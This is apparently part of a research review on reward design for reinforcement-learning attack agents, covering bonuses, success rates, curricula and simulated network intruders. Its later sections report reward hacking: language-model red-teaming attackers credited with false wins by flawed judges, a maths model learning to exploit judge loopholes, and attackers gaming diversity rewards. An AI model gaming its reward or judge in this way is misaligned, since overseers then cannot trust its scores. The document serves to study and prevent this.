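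Normann and colleagues suggest that the round bonus encouraged a shortcut. Agents trained with it often tried familiar exploits in their first round, before they had evidence that these would work. This explanation fits the results, since agents kept succeeding in training with every reward but succeeded less often on new machines. A bonus that never makes failure score better than success can still affect which successful strategy the agent learns, and the fastest strategy on the training machines may not work on others.

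Even on the training machines, ranking every success above every failure doesn't guarantee that the most reliable agent scores best. If an agent succeeds with probability p and receives an average bonus of b when it does, its expected reward is

$$p(1+b) - (1-p) = p(2+b) - 1$$

Suppose a careful agent succeeds 90% of the time and takes 14 rounds, which earns it a round bonus of 0.3. A hasty agent succeeds 75% of the time and takes 4 rounds, which earns it a bonus of 0.8. The careful agent scores 1.07 and the hasty one 1.10, so training favours the less reliable agent.

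If success scores D more than failure and the bonus is at most B, an agent may score higher by giving up as much as B/(D+B) of its successes to earn the bonus. This fraction is almost a third for the round bonus (D = 2, B = 0.95) and less than 5% for the cost bonus (B = 0.1). Designers can use the formula to choose the size of a bonus once they have decided how much reliability they would trade for speed. Normann and colleagues fixed their weights in advance and didn't test others, so their results can't separate the effect of rewarding rounds from the effect of a much larger bonus.

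The training method can also magnify a small bonus. In group-relative training, if all attempts in a group succeed, only the bonus distinguishes them. The usual version divides the reward differences within a group by their spread, which would make a gap of 0.02 between two successes count as much as a gap between success and failure in another group. Normann and colleagues left this division out, so small differences stayed small. Bonuses for successful attempts can refine an agent that already succeeds sometimes, but they can't help an agent find its first success, because failed attempts never receive them.

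The final agent, trained with the cost bonus, succeeded within 20 rounds in 93.3% of 120 runs on a separate benchmark, compared with 79.2% before reinforcement learning. Normann and colleagues didn't test the agents trained with the other rewards on this benchmark, so the improvement can't be credited to the bonus.

### How large the reward for success should be

The simplest way to keep bonuses from outweighing success is to make the reward for success enormous. This is safe in theory, but it can make the smaller rewards impossible to learn from. *Inverting Self-Triggered Control* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem for simulated attackers that jam the control signals of a pendulum, a cart balancing a pole, or a small drone. The attacker's goal is to crash the machine with as little jamming as possible.

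At each step, it receives

$$r = \pm 1 + \frac{V}{V_{\text{scale}}} - w\Big(\frac{\bar\tau}{\tau_{\max}}\Big)^2$$

and an additional 100 if the machine crashes. V measures how far the machine is from its stable position, and V_scale is a constant for each machine. The first term is +1 if V has just increased and −1 otherwise. The last term is a penalty for jamming, where τ̄ is a running average of how long the attacker jams at a time and τ_max is the longest it can.

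Haroon and colleagues decided against giving the attacker 1000 for a crash, the amount the defender loses, because 1000 is at least a hundred times the difference in penalty between jamming all the time and jamming half the time. With w = 10, the largest value they tried, the penalty per step is 10 when the running average is at its maximum and 2.5 when it is at half the maximum. The difference of 7.5 is less than a hundredth of a 1000 reward but about a thirteenth of a 100 reward. Their attackers used a neural network to estimate the value of each action, and Haroon and colleagues argue that a reward of 1000 would dominate these estimates and hide the small differences between jamming and waiting.

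The paper doesn't report an experiment comparing the two crash rewards, so how much difference the change made is unknown. The reasoning is plausible, and it fits the evidence from Bates and colleagues that training can be sensitive to the scale of rewards. With the smaller crash reward of 100, the trained attackers crashed all four defenders of each machine in every test episode, so that reward was large enough to train successful attackers.

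The earlier calculation for circling also implies a lower cap on bonuses, since a reward R for success outweighs waiting only if waiting earns less than (1−γ)R per step. Haroon and colleagues used γ = 0.99, so the cap is 1 per step with a crash reward of 100 and 10 per step with 1000. The +1 for rising instability reaches the cap of 1 on its own, but an attacker can't collect it at every step forever, because instability that keeps growing eventually causes a crash.

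The same ±1 term did affect how the attackers succeeded. Near the stable position, it rewards even the slightest drift, which encourages constant jamming. Haroon and colleagues blame it for poor results against two of the four drone defenders. The attackers still crashed the drone every time, but they needed about 1.07 and 1.24 seconds of jamming on average, compared with 0.60 and 0.64 for a simple jammer with a fixed rhythm. Results also varied much more between training runs than they did against the other two defenders.

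Haroon and colleagues leave a potential-based replacement to future work. V would be a natural candidate for the potential, since it is zero at the stable position and the attacker would lose any reward it gained from drift that the defender then corrects.

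## How often an agent must succeed before success-only training works

Supporters of all three positions can agree that an agent rewarded only for success learns nothing about its task until an attempt succeeds, but they disagree about how serious an obstacle this is. An agent that already succeeds once in ten attempts may not need bonuses, but without them, training may never get started for an agent that succeeds once in a million. For group-relative training, the effect of the starting success rate is easy to calculate.

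### The chance that a group contains both outcomes

Suppose an agent makes K attempts at one task, and each succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All of them succeed with probability $p^K$ and all of them fail with probability $(1-p)^K$, so the chance that the group contains both successes and failures is

$$1 - p^K - (1-p)^K$$

Under a success-only reward, the agent learns only from these mixed groups, because in any other group every attempt's reward equals the group's average.

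| Success rate per attempt | Mixed groups, K = 4 | Mixed groups, K = 8 | Mixed groups, K = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 6.2% |
| 1% | 3.9% | 7.7% | 47.4% |
| 10% | 34.4% | 57.0% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 87.5% | 99.2% | Almost 100% |
| 76% | 66.3% | 88.9% | Almost 100% |

With eight attempts per group, most groups are uninformative once the success rate falls below about 8.3%. Larger groups don't help much when success is very rare. At a success rate of 0.1%, moving from 8 to 64 attempts makes a mixed group, one with both successes and failures, about eight times as likely but requires eight times as many attempts.

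The length of training matters too. Normann and colleagues trained their privilege-escalation agent on ten groups of eight attempts per step, or 10,000 groups over 1,000 steps. With a success rate of 0.1%, an agent would get about 80 mixed groups even if it never improved. That might be enough to start learning, since each success makes further successes more likely. With a success rate of one in a million, the expected number of mixed groups is 0.08.

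Uninformative groups can still affect the agent. Many training methods penalise drift from the starting model, and *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports that this penalty dominates the updates on maths problems where all 512 attempts had the same outcome. Such groups mostly keep the agent close to its starting point.

PPO doesn't need a group of attempts to include both successes and failures, because it compares each attempt with a learned prediction. A success can therefore exceed the prediction even if every attempt on that network succeeded. But if no attempt on any network succeeds, even PPO can't learn anything from a success-only reward.

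The formula also assumes that p is the same for every task. Normann and colleagues' agent succeeded in 76.0% of 300 held-out runs before reinforcement learning, which would make 88.9% of groups mixed if all tasks were equally hard. Any variation between tasks lowers that share, so 88.9% is an upper limit. An agent that always solved 76% of tasks and never solved the rest would have the same average but no mixed groups. The actual share was probably below 88.9%, because the same agent's success rate varied across the 12 scenarios of a separate benchmark. It succeeded in at least nine of ten runs on most scenarios, about half the runs on two, and no runs on one.

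### One reward, two orders of moves

How often an agent earns a reward also depends on details of the simulator. *Less is more?* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) is an earlier report on the defenders in their 2026 comparison. In training, these agents received +1 for each step that ended with no compromised node.

If the attacker moves first, the defender can repair the damage before the step ends and earn the reward. If the defender moves first and has no decoys, the step can end with a clean network only when the attacker idles, which it does in 10% of steps. The table gives the average number of compromised nodes, so lower is better. The dense reward subtracts 1 for each compromised node.

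| Nodes | Attacker first: sparse | Attacker first: dense | Defender first: sparse | Defender first: dense | Defender first, with decoys: sparse | Defender first, with decoys: dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.22 | 0 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 1.06 | 1.33 | 0 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 1.57 | 3.91 | 1.76 | 0 | 1.48 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 4.99 | 6.98 | 2.88 | 0 | 3.30 |
| 50 | 0.90 | 7.68 | 12.68 | 8.30 | 1.36 | 8.42 |

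Without decoys, the best possible score is 0.90 whether the attacker or the defender moves first. The sparse reward led to that score on every network when the attacker moved first, but it did worse than the dense reward on networks of ten or more nodes when the defender moved first. Decoys let the defender block attacks in advance, so it could again earn the reward regularly, and the sparse reward regained its advantage over the dense reward.

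The order of moves can greatly change the early feedback. In an invented example, an untrained defender restores a node half the time and only scans otherwise. Starting from a clean network, it earns the reward on the first step 55% of the time if the attacker moves first, and 10% of the time if the defender does. When the defender moves first, its choice can't affect that first reward, because there is nothing to restore yet. On a large network, the attacker can then get many nodes ahead, and the defender needs a long run of good moves and idle steps before it earns another reward. This may be why the sparse reward did worse as the network grew.

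Steady training wasn't a sign of good training here, because an agent that rarely gets feedback changes little. On the 50-node network with the defender moving first and no decoys, Bates and colleagues measured much less fluctuation during training with the sparse reward (0.00002) than with the dense one (0.0121), but the sparse agents ended up worse.

### A dense reward against a stalled control

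Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, measured how many groups give the agent something to learn from under different rewards. In their task, which is not an attack, a language model rewrites a question so that a search system will find a document containing the answer. The binary reward depends only on whether such a document appears near the top of the results. The dense rewards give graded credit for the search results, and some add a model's score on a rubric, a list of criteria based on experts' judgements of 100 rewrites.

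| Method | Groups with differing rewards | Answer in the top three results |
|---|---|---|
| Original question, no rewriting | – | 71.91% |
| Rewriting by prompting alone | – | 67.90% |
| Binary reward | 6.5% | 67.96% |
| Dense reward, search results only | 41.4% | 71.94% |
| Dense reward with rubric | 43.9–44.6% | 73.62–74.00% |

The model trained on the binary reward did no better than prompting, which looks like the stalled learning that this control was meant to expose. But Bansal and colleagues resampled uninformative groups only for the dense rewards, because resampling would have hidden the stall in the binary run. Resampling replaces groups with identical rewards so that each update contains useful comparisons (*EP-GRPO*, 2026). The final scores therefore combine the effects of the reward and the resampling. The shares of groups with differing rewards don't have this problem, because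 Bansal and colleagues measured them before training began.

The stall also seems to have had a different cause from the one an attacker would face. Bansal and colleagues report that every attempt failed in 18.34% of groups under the binary reward. If this figure and the 6.5% describe the same groups, every attempt succeeded in the remaining 75%, so most of the uninformative questions were too easy rather than too hard. Prompting alone put the answer in the top ten results 80.6% of the time. If every question had that success rate, 82% of groups would be mixed. Only 6.5% were, so the formula can be far off when tasks vary in difficulty.

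The dense reward for search results made over six times as many groups informative as the binary reward, but this extra feedback wasn't enough by itself to improve on the original question. The trained model only matched it for the top three results and did worse for the top ten (81.96% against 83.32%). It improved on the original question in both tests only with the rubric.

### Starting rate and reward type together

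In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) varied both the starting success rate and the reward, again on tasks unrelated to attacks. They took a model that solved one competition maths problem 3.9% of the time and used supervised training to make versions that solved it more or less often. They then trained each version with a sparse reward for the correct answer or a dense reward that also gave credit for five intermediate results.

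| Success before reinforcement learning | After sparse reward | After dense reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |

The dense reward made a very large difference at 3.9% and almost none at 26.6%. At 0%, the model's average dense reward rose to about 0.6 although it never gave the right answer, so a rising reward didn't mean success was near. The experiment used a single problem and 128 test attempts per condition. The dense reward was also unusually good, because Clay and colleagues knew the solution and could pick out the steps that mattered.

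In another task, models had to reproduce a film quotation exactly. With the sparse reward, a model that initially succeeded 3.5% of the time made little progress for 40 training steps but eventually reached 99.9%. A smaller model that started at 0.5% reached only 10% with the sparse reward, but nearly 50% with a dense reward for similarity to the quotation. When supervised training had first raised the smaller model's success rate to 14%, however, the dense reward did worse than the sparse one, probably because it gave too much credit for near misses.

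There seems to be no universal threshold. A starting success rate of 3.5% was plenty for the quotation, while 3.9% was too low for the maths problem, though the models also differed. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, substantially improving a model with outcome rewards alone can take exponentially many reward checks.

Studies of other tasks fit the general pattern. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that a success-only reward was enough for mazes, which the model could often solve before training, but gave little useful feedback on two harder puzzles, which it almost never solved. *T1* (2026) trained agents to complete long tasks by typing commands, and rewarded each automatic check they passed because complete successes were too rare. In robot manipulation, *AtomicRL* (2026) found that dense rewards helped most while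 success was rare, and gradually reduced their weight because they might later distract the agent from finishing the task.

### More successes without bonuses

A designer can also make early successes more common without changing the reward, by giving the agent demonstrations, easier tasks or a start nearer the goal. If training ends on the real task from its normal starting point, these methods don't change which policy scores best on that task, though they can still bias which policy the agent finds.

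Normann and colleagues point out that training on verified outcomes can reinforce only behavior that sometimes succeeds, so they started with demonstrations. They trained their model on 2,000 successful attempts by a larger model, which raised its success rate on the separate benchmark from 40.8% to 79.2%. The initial 40.8% was high enough for group-relative training, so reinforcement learning might have worked without the demonstrations, at least on the easier scenarios.

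Demonstrations teach only the tactics that the demonstrator uses. After training on them, the agent never solved one scenario, which involved a kind of weakness that the demonstrations didn't cover. Reinforcement learning didn't cover that weakness either, and it raised success in the scenario only to two runs in ten. Demonstrations can also include steps that the agent would have no reason to take. When the larger model had access to hidden solutions, its attempts were shorter and succeeded more often, but agents trained on those attempts succeeded in 65.2% of held-out runs, compared with 73.2% for agents trained on demonstrations produced without the solutions.

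Too much training on demonstrations can bring back the original problem by making an agent's attempts too similar. If the agent always tries the same thing, its attempts will either all succeed or all fail, so comparing them gives no feedback. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports that 85% of groups of attempts gave no feedback at the worst point of such a training run.

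Some of the best evidence for starting with easier tasks comes from simulated attackers. In *NASimJax*, Simon, Carrasquel and colleagues (2026) generated random networks and varied their density, meaning how likely their subnets were to be connected. With fewer connections, the attacker can reach fewer machines and needs fewer steps. On networks of 26 and 40 machines, attackers trained at the lowest density did best on average, even on denser networks than they had trained on. On networks of 16 machines, the training density made little difference.

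Simon and colleagues also tried methods that choose training networks by how much room the agent has to improve. After training on dense 26-machine networks, attackers with memory solved more than 90% of test networks with these methods, but only about 19% when each training network was a new random one. But a curriculum needs some tasks that the agent can already learn from. One method, which makes small changes to earlier networks, struggled when nearly all the generated networks were hard. On the densest 40-machine setting, attackers trained with it solved about 31%, compared with 72% and 55% for two methods that replay useful networks unchanged.

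These attackers earned about 50 points of reward for each sensitive machine and 1 for each machine discovered, and lost 1 to 3 for each action, so they weren't trained on success alone. The experiment is good evidence that easier networks help, but it doesn't show that easier networks can replace bonuses. *Applying Action Masking and Curriculum Learning Techniques to Improve Data Efficiency* (2024) also found that, for defenders of simulated industrial systems, moving from easy to hard settings worked better than training only on the hard one.

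Easy tasks can teach habits that fail later. An attacker that first trains without a defender learns that noisy scanning carries no penalty, and may take a long time to unlearn this. Simon and colleagues' simulator has no defender, and they measured how many networks the attackers solved, not how quickly or quietly, so their results can't rule out this problem.

Starting the agent nearer the goal can help much more than starting at the beginning when an attack has many steps. Suppose an attack takes nine steps, an untrained agent gets each one right 30% of the time, and any mistake ends the attempt. The agent completes the whole attack about twice in 100,000 attempts, and only 0.016% of groups of eight attempts are mixed, meaning they contain both successes and failures. If it starts two steps from the goal, it succeeds 9% of the time and 53% of groups are mixed. Once it gets each of those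 two steps right 90% of the time, the designer can move the start back by one step. The agent then succeeds 24% of the time and 89% of groups are mixed. When it has learned the last eight steps to the same 90% level and starts from the beginning, it succeeds 13% of the time and 67% of groups are mixed.

Kim, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Where to Start, How to Move*, tested this approach on language-model agents that complete ordinary tasks with software tools, replaying the first part of a successful attempt and letting the agent continue. Across three model sizes, starting near the end worked better when a fixed rule decided when to move the start. Moving the start in smaller increments didn't consistently help by itself. To reach a chosen success rate on hard reasoning problems, *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) adjusts how much of a known solution the model sees. Showing more usually made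 success more likely, but not always, partly because the model might not have written those steps itself.

This method needs at least one known successful attack, and it can bias the agent towards that attack's route. If the attack goes through a particular server, the agent practises finishing from there and may never learn to finish from anywhere else. The agent also starts with information that somebody else collected, so it may learn to use scan results before it learns which scans to run.

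### The missing experiment

None of these experiments varies the starting success rate and the reward independently for an attack agent. An experiment that did would keep the attacker, simulator, networks, learning algorithm and number of attempts fixed. It might train the attacker from starting success rates of 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50% with each of four rewards: success only, success plus ordinary progress bonuses, success plus potential-based shaping, and success plus a small efficiency bonus given only to successful attempts. Ten training runs per combination would make 200 in total.

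The starting success rate is hard to set without changing anything else. The researchers could train copies of one attacker on the same demonstrations for different lengths of time and choose copies with the desired rates. These copies would also behave differently in other ways, so a second version of the experiment should set the rates by starting episodes at different distances from the goal. If bonuses stop helping at roughly the same success rate in both versions, the rate itself probably determines whether they help.

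The comparison would need PPO or another method that credits individual steps separately, because potential-based shaping might otherwise have no effect. The researchers would have to tune the scale of each reward separately and apply any resampling to every reward. They should measure success on new networks from the normal starting point, and report how many runs never started learning and how much reward the attackers collected without succeeding.

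Simon and colleagues' simulator would be a reasonable choice because every network it generates has a solution and it runs quickly. A run of 500 million steps would take about two minutes at its peak measured speed of 4 million steps per second, though large networks would probably be slower. The simulator has no defender, so the researchers would have to add one to test whether bonuses make attackers easier to detect.

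If progress bonuses helped only at low starting success rates, a designer could use them early and then remove them, or use demonstrations to raise the success rate first. If bonuses still produced more successes than success-only training from a starting rate of 50%, the rarity of early successes couldn't be the only reason they help. If success-only training worked better even from a starting rate of 0.1%, the case for progress bonuses would be much weaker, at least in that simulator.

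## What agents have been seen to do for the bonus instead of the goal

Researchers can calculate which behaviour a reward favours, but they have to train agents to see whether the problem arises in practice. The evidence for the cases below varies a lot in quality. A case counts as demonstrated if researchers observed the behaviour and could tie it to a reward term, as suggested if the data fit but another explanation remains, and as conjectured if researchers only name the risk.

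### Attackers that collect machines

The most obvious danger is that an attacker keeps taking over machines or repeating scans and never reaches its target. No published controlled experiment seems to show this in CyberBattleSim, CybORG or NASim, another widely used intrusion simulator. Such an experiment would train the same attacker with and without the bonus and count how often each version reached the target. Goel and colleagues' remark about attackers inflating their reward with repeated low-value connections is closer to a conjecture than a result.

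The closest thing to evidence comes from Potteiger and colleagues' CybORG attackers, which took many points from the defenders under the default reward but seldom disrupted the target server. This suggests that the attackers took over machines for points instead of pursuing the server, but they may never have learned how to reach it.

In NASim, the reward for compromising machines usually matches the goal. *Autonomous Penetration Testing using Reinforcement Learning* (2019) defines the reward as the value of any newly compromised machine minus the cost of the action. The stated goal is to compromise every machine with a positive value at the lowest cost, so an attacker that takes them all has done what it was meant to do. A designer who cares about only one machine can set the value of the others to zero.

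Some rewards also make repetition pointless. *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability* (2025) describes a version of NASim with a bonus for each host that a scan discovers. The agent can discover each host only once but loses reward for every scan, so repeating a scan only lowers its total. Simon and colleagues' attackers earned 1 for each machine they discovered and lost at least 1 per action, so a scan that found a single machine gave them no net reward.

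The lack of documented cases is therefore weak evidence that careless bonuses are safe. Researchers might also miss the behaviour, because they often compare CyberBattleSim attackers by total reward, as Kunz and colleagues do. With Goel and colleagues' machine values, ten workstations score as much as one domain controller, so an attacker that ignored the critical machines could look competent.

### A penalty that stopped an attacker from attacking

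The clearest demonstration in a network simulator involves a one-point penalty. Kunz and colleagues used A2C, a policy-gradient method, to train attackers on a CyberBattleSim network of ten machines with no defender. Attackers often try impossible moves, such as connecting to a machine with the wrong credentials. The software replaced each impossible move with a random valid one, and the researchers compared three ways of rewarding the attacker when this happened.

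| Reward for an impossible move | Attacker's score |
|---|---|
| −1 | 0 |
| Whatever the random replacement earned | 283 |
| 0 | 359 |

The penalised attacker never chose "connect", the action that takes over another machine using stolen credentials, because many combinations of machine, port and credentials are invalid. It chose only moves that were always valid, even though they earned nothing. The score is the simulator's own reward, not a separate measure of success, but an attacker that never connects can't move through the network. The table gives one score per condition and no confidence intervals, so the gap between 283 and 359 may be noise. Noise is much less likely to explain why the attacker never used a necessary action.

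The penalty probably didn't change which policy was best, since a skilled attacker makes few impossible moves. But a half-trained attacker makes many, and could score higher by never attacking. If it collected 359 points and made 400 impossible moves in a 2,000-step episode, its total would be −41. Such penalties are common. For example, the basic NetSecGame reward in *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents* deducts 10 for a failed action, a tenth of the reward for success.

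An attacker can also stall for reasons unrelated to its reward. When Kunz and colleagues trained an attacker and a defender together, the attacker averaged only 6 points in 2,000 steps, even on a network with no defender. An attacker that moved at random collected 61 points in 140 steps against a random defender. During training, the defender kept breaking its availability rule, which ended the episode before the attacker could get far. After the researchers let episodes continue past a violation, the trained attacker scored 309.7 on the undefended network. A later table gives 117.9 for what looks like the same test, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

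### False wins in judged attacks

A model that judges success can reward an attacker for attacks that failed. Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, studied this problem in tests of guardrails for financial services. A guardrail is a filter that screens the requests and responses of a language model, and red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The attacker, a 21-billion-parameter language model, wrote 12 attacks for each of four goals in each of 50 rounds. For most targets that needed a judge, the judge rated from 0 to 1 how well the response complied with the policy, and the attacker's reward was 1 minus this rating. A rating below 0.25 counted as a win.

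Liu and colleagues found that more attacks could be rewarded as wins than were confirmed as violations. In one task, the attacker had to get a prescribed piece of personal data past a detector. An attack that omitted or changed the data left the detector nothing to catch, but it might still look like a successful evasion. In other tasks, the judge sometimes credited an attack because the response violated a different policy from the one under test.

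Liu and colleagues compared several automatic checks for missing data on 800 cases written by attackers and 1,200 adapted from a public dataset. The table shows how often each check overlooked data that was present, which would deny a valid attack its reward, and how often it accepted an attack without the data. TypeSafe Jev is a model built to make decisions rather than write text.

| Check | Attacker-written: overlooked | Attacker-written: wrongly accepted | Public: overlooked | Public: wrongly accepted | Median time |
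|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archived language-model check | 11.0% | 13.5% | – | – | – |
| Text recognition and matching | 19.0% | 5.0% | 8.3% | 3.0% | 0.32 s |
| Opus 4.8 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 1.7% | 2.2% | 3.6 s |
| TypeSafe Jev | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 0.18 s |

If these rates held during training, an attacker that always left the data out would get credit for 13.5% of its attempts under the archived check and 2.5% under Jev. The training reward already checked for the exact value and gave no credit for evasion when that value was missing, so the attacker had little to gain from leaving the data out. However, an exact match can also reject valid attacks.

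The evidence on misjudged responses is more direct. Liu and colleagues looked for wins where the explanation from the judge, Opus 4.8, suggested that it had credited the wrong violation. One author then compared each attack's goal with the response and confirmed 274 false wins. The judge therefore did reward failed attacks, but the review doesn't establish how often, because it covered only cases that already looked suspicious and had a single reviewer.

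The next table compares other models with the judge, Opus, on recorded attacks. Precision is the share of the wins a model credited that Opus had also credited, recall is the share of the wins Opus credited that the model also credited, and F1 combines the two. AUC measures how well the model ranks wins above failures, where 0.5 is chance.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | AUC | Agreement with Opus | Known false wins rejected |
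|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypeSafe Jev | 98.9% | 66.5% | 0.795 | 0.974 | 80.3% | 81.4% |
| Laya, before training on Opus's labels | 26.3% | 66.5% | 0.377 | 0.596 | 52.7% | – |
| Laya, after training on Opus's labels | 80.7% | 84.0% | 0.824 | 0.971 | 92.3% | – |
| CLM-8B | 66.8% | 90.0% | 0.767 | 0.746 | 69.3% | – |

Agreement with a judge is a poor measure of accuracy when the judge makes mistakes. A model that copied Opus perfectly would agree with it 100% of the time and repeat all 274 false wins. Jev rejected 223 of them, but it also rejected a third of all the wins Opus credited, so some of its success may come from being strict in general. The rows also aren't directly comparable. Their precision, recall and agreement imply that wins made up about 21% of the test cases for Laya, but 56% to 58% for Jev and CLM-8B.

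Liu and colleagues warn that a judge's error doesn't prove that the attacker learned to exploit it. An attacker could receive false wins at the same rate throughout training without seeking them out. Liu and colleagues didn't retrain the attacker with a better judge, so it is still a conjecture that these agents learned to exploit the judge's errors.

### When a judge's error becomes a habit

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found*, trained a small language model to solve maths problems with a judge as its only source of reward, while a hidden checker recorded whether each answer was correct. Some judges accepted worthless answers, such as a lone opening bracket. To distinguish learned exploitation from the judge's initial errors, they counted a flaw as exploited only if the share of wrong answers that used it and were accepted by the judge was at least 5 percentage points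 above its starting level in two consecutive evaluations.

A flaw in the judge wasn't enough to cause exploitation. The original model wrote such answers in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so Lyu and colleagues planted them during earlier fine-tuning. Control runs without planted answers showed no exploitation in 300 training steps. With planted answers, the model exploited a flaw in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems and in none of the 12 runs on easy ones.

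Before reinforcement learning began, Lyu and colleagues estimated how many rewarded responses each flaw would produce per step:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat{p} \times \text{FPR}$$

Here N is the number of responses per step, p̂ is the share of responses that use the flaw, and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate, the share of those flawed responses it accepts. With 256 responses per step, a flaw that appears in 2% of responses and that the judge accepts 60% of the time has an exposure of 3.1. A flaw that appears in 0.3% of responses and that the judge accepts 90% of the time has an exposure of 0.7. The flaw with the highest exposure was exploited first in all 12 runs. Ranking the flaws by FPR alone identified the first one exploited in only six runs.

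Group-relative training gives an exploit more credit on hard problems, where fewer other attempts succeed. If the judge wrongly rewards one exploit and the other seven attempts in the group fail, the exploit's advantage under the method used here is 2.47. If five other attempts also earn the reward, its advantage is 0.54. If attackers learn in the same way, false wins should be most dangerous when real wins are rare. Lyu and colleagues didn't test attackers, and the planted answers made exploitation more likely.

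*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports a clear case in which an attacker trained against one defence earned high scores by exploiting a known bias of language models. Those scores provided no meaningful evidence of whether the defence was robust. The case demonstrates the behaviour, but it is only a single example.

Other warnings are still conjectures. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that an attacker might be rewarded for finding weaknesses in the grader instead of the target. *Learning to Inject* (2026) concerns prompt injection, where instructions hidden in a document or web page hijack a model that reads it. It argues that rewarding the attacker for making the target more compliant is a weak proxy for the real goal, because a more compliant target may still take the wrong action.

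### Narrow detectors and rewards for diversity

An automatic detector can avoid a judge's mistakes but still measure the wrong thing. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) first trained separate attackers for single goals, each rewarded by a detector. The detector for malicious code checked only whether the response contained code, because whether code is malicious depends heavily on context. The attacker learned to make vague requests that produced code, harmful or not. Some attackers repeated an example from their instructions.

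Padmakumar and colleagues then trained attackers on many goals at once, with a judge answering a list of questions about each response. These attackers wrote more complex attacks, and the researchers found no significant examples of reward hacking, their term for earning reward without achieving the goal. Their experiments demonstrate that attackers exploited the code detector, but only suggest that the new method helps, because the goals, instructions and type of reward all changed together.

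For the attacker that did best on the validation tests, training raised the success rate from 33.9% to 85% on the goals it had trained on, and from 20.9% to 29.4% on new goals, which detectors scored. Because both the goals and the scoring differed, the gap between 85% and 29.4% doesn't measure reward hacking. The detectors also failed to recognise some of the code that the targets produced.

A reward for diversity gives an attacker that has found one reliable attack a reason to look for others. *DiveR-CT* (2024) argues that training an attacker only to maximise success sacrifices variety, although red-teaming is supposed to find many different weaknesses. Padmakumar and colleagues found that successful attacks from their best trained models were slightly less varied than those from the untrained model.

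Padmakumar and colleagues therefore tried adding a reward for attacks that differed from a fixed set written by the untrained model. In one training setup, this slightly reduced success on the training goals but improved variety and success on new goals. In the setup that had worked best without the diversity reward, adding it made training collapse, with very low success even on the training goals. They weighted the two rewards equally and didn't have the computing resources to try other weights.

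Training did collapse, but the cause is uncertain. The appendix lists a reward of 0.2 for a successful attack, while the main text gives 1.0 for what seems to be the same setup. If 0.2 is right, an attacker could gain more by reducing its average similarity to the fixed set by 0.3 than by succeeding. If 1.0 is right, success is worth much more, and unstable training becomes a more likely explanation. With either value, an attacker could also keep earning the bonus for low similarity by repeating the same unusual attack.

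*RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (2025) also reports that attackers tend to reward-hack diversity objectives. But *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming*, which rewarded differences in attack style, reports more variety with very little loss of success, though it found its method sensitive to the details of the reward.

### When the bonus is part of the goal

A bonus that changes an attacker's behaviour doesn't necessarily make it worse. The designer may want an attack to be fast, quiet or different from earlier ones for its own sake, and a reward for success alone doesn't account for these qualities. One way to tell a second objective from a proxy is to ask whether the designer would still want the behaviour if it didn't raise the success rate. A company testing whether it would notice a careful intruder would still want a quiet attacker, but nobody would want one that never connects to another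 machine.

Speed is often part of the stated task. In Nyberg and colleagues' simulator, the attacker has to carry out certain attack steps while avoiding unnecessary ones, so the 1-point deduction for any other step reflects part of the goal. Each attempt also succeeds or fails at random, and steps that would take an intruder longer are less likely to succeed. A step with a 25% chance of success needs four attempts on average and loses the attacker about 4 points, compared with 1 for a step that always works. The attacker therefore learns to avoid slow steps without a separate penalty for them.

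*Behaviour-Diverse Automatic Penetration Testing* (2022) encourages faster attacks in NASim by penalising its attacker for each action. It omits this penalty in a modified CAGE environment because discounting already favours faster attacks.

Designers have also built stealth into the reward. In *Catch Me If You Can* (2023), the attacker loses 1 per action and 50 if a defender detects the action, and gains 100 for reaching the goal, so it can risk detection when the expected gain is large enough. In *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Environment to Minimize Learner's Achievable Reward* (2023), the attacker receives 1 if it reaches the most powerful administrator account undetected and 0 otherwise.

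These rewards can favour different behaviour when an attack is unlikely to succeed. Suppose an attack succeeds with probability q and otherwise leads to one detection. With the penalty of 50, and ignoring the cost of actions, its expected reward is 100q − 50(1 − q), so not attacking scores better if q is below a third. With the all-or-nothing reward, attacking scores better if there is any chance of undetected success. The penalty makes sense if detection is itself harmful, for example because it alerts the defender to later attacks. If the designer only wants undetected successes, the all-or-nothing reward fits that goal and doesn't encourage the attacker to stall, but it provides less feedback early in training.

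In *Exposing Surveillance Detection Routes via Reinforcement Learning, Attack Graphs, and Cyber Terrain*, Huang, Cody and colleagues (2022) measured how simulated attackers respond to a growing penalty for risk. The attacker explores a network to learn what services its machines run, while trying not to trigger defences. It earns 1 point for each service it finds and 100 for finding all the services on a target machine. It loses 1 to 5 points for scanning, depending on the type of service, and 2 to 6 for exploiting. Huang and colleagues multiplied these penalties by a scale factor and trained attackers for three targets.

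| Scale factor | Services explored, first target | Services explored, each of the other two | High-risk machines controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 207 | 207 | 2 |
| 3 | 166 | 166 | 1 |
| 5 | 102 | 134 | 1 |
| 11 | 72 | 104 | 1 |

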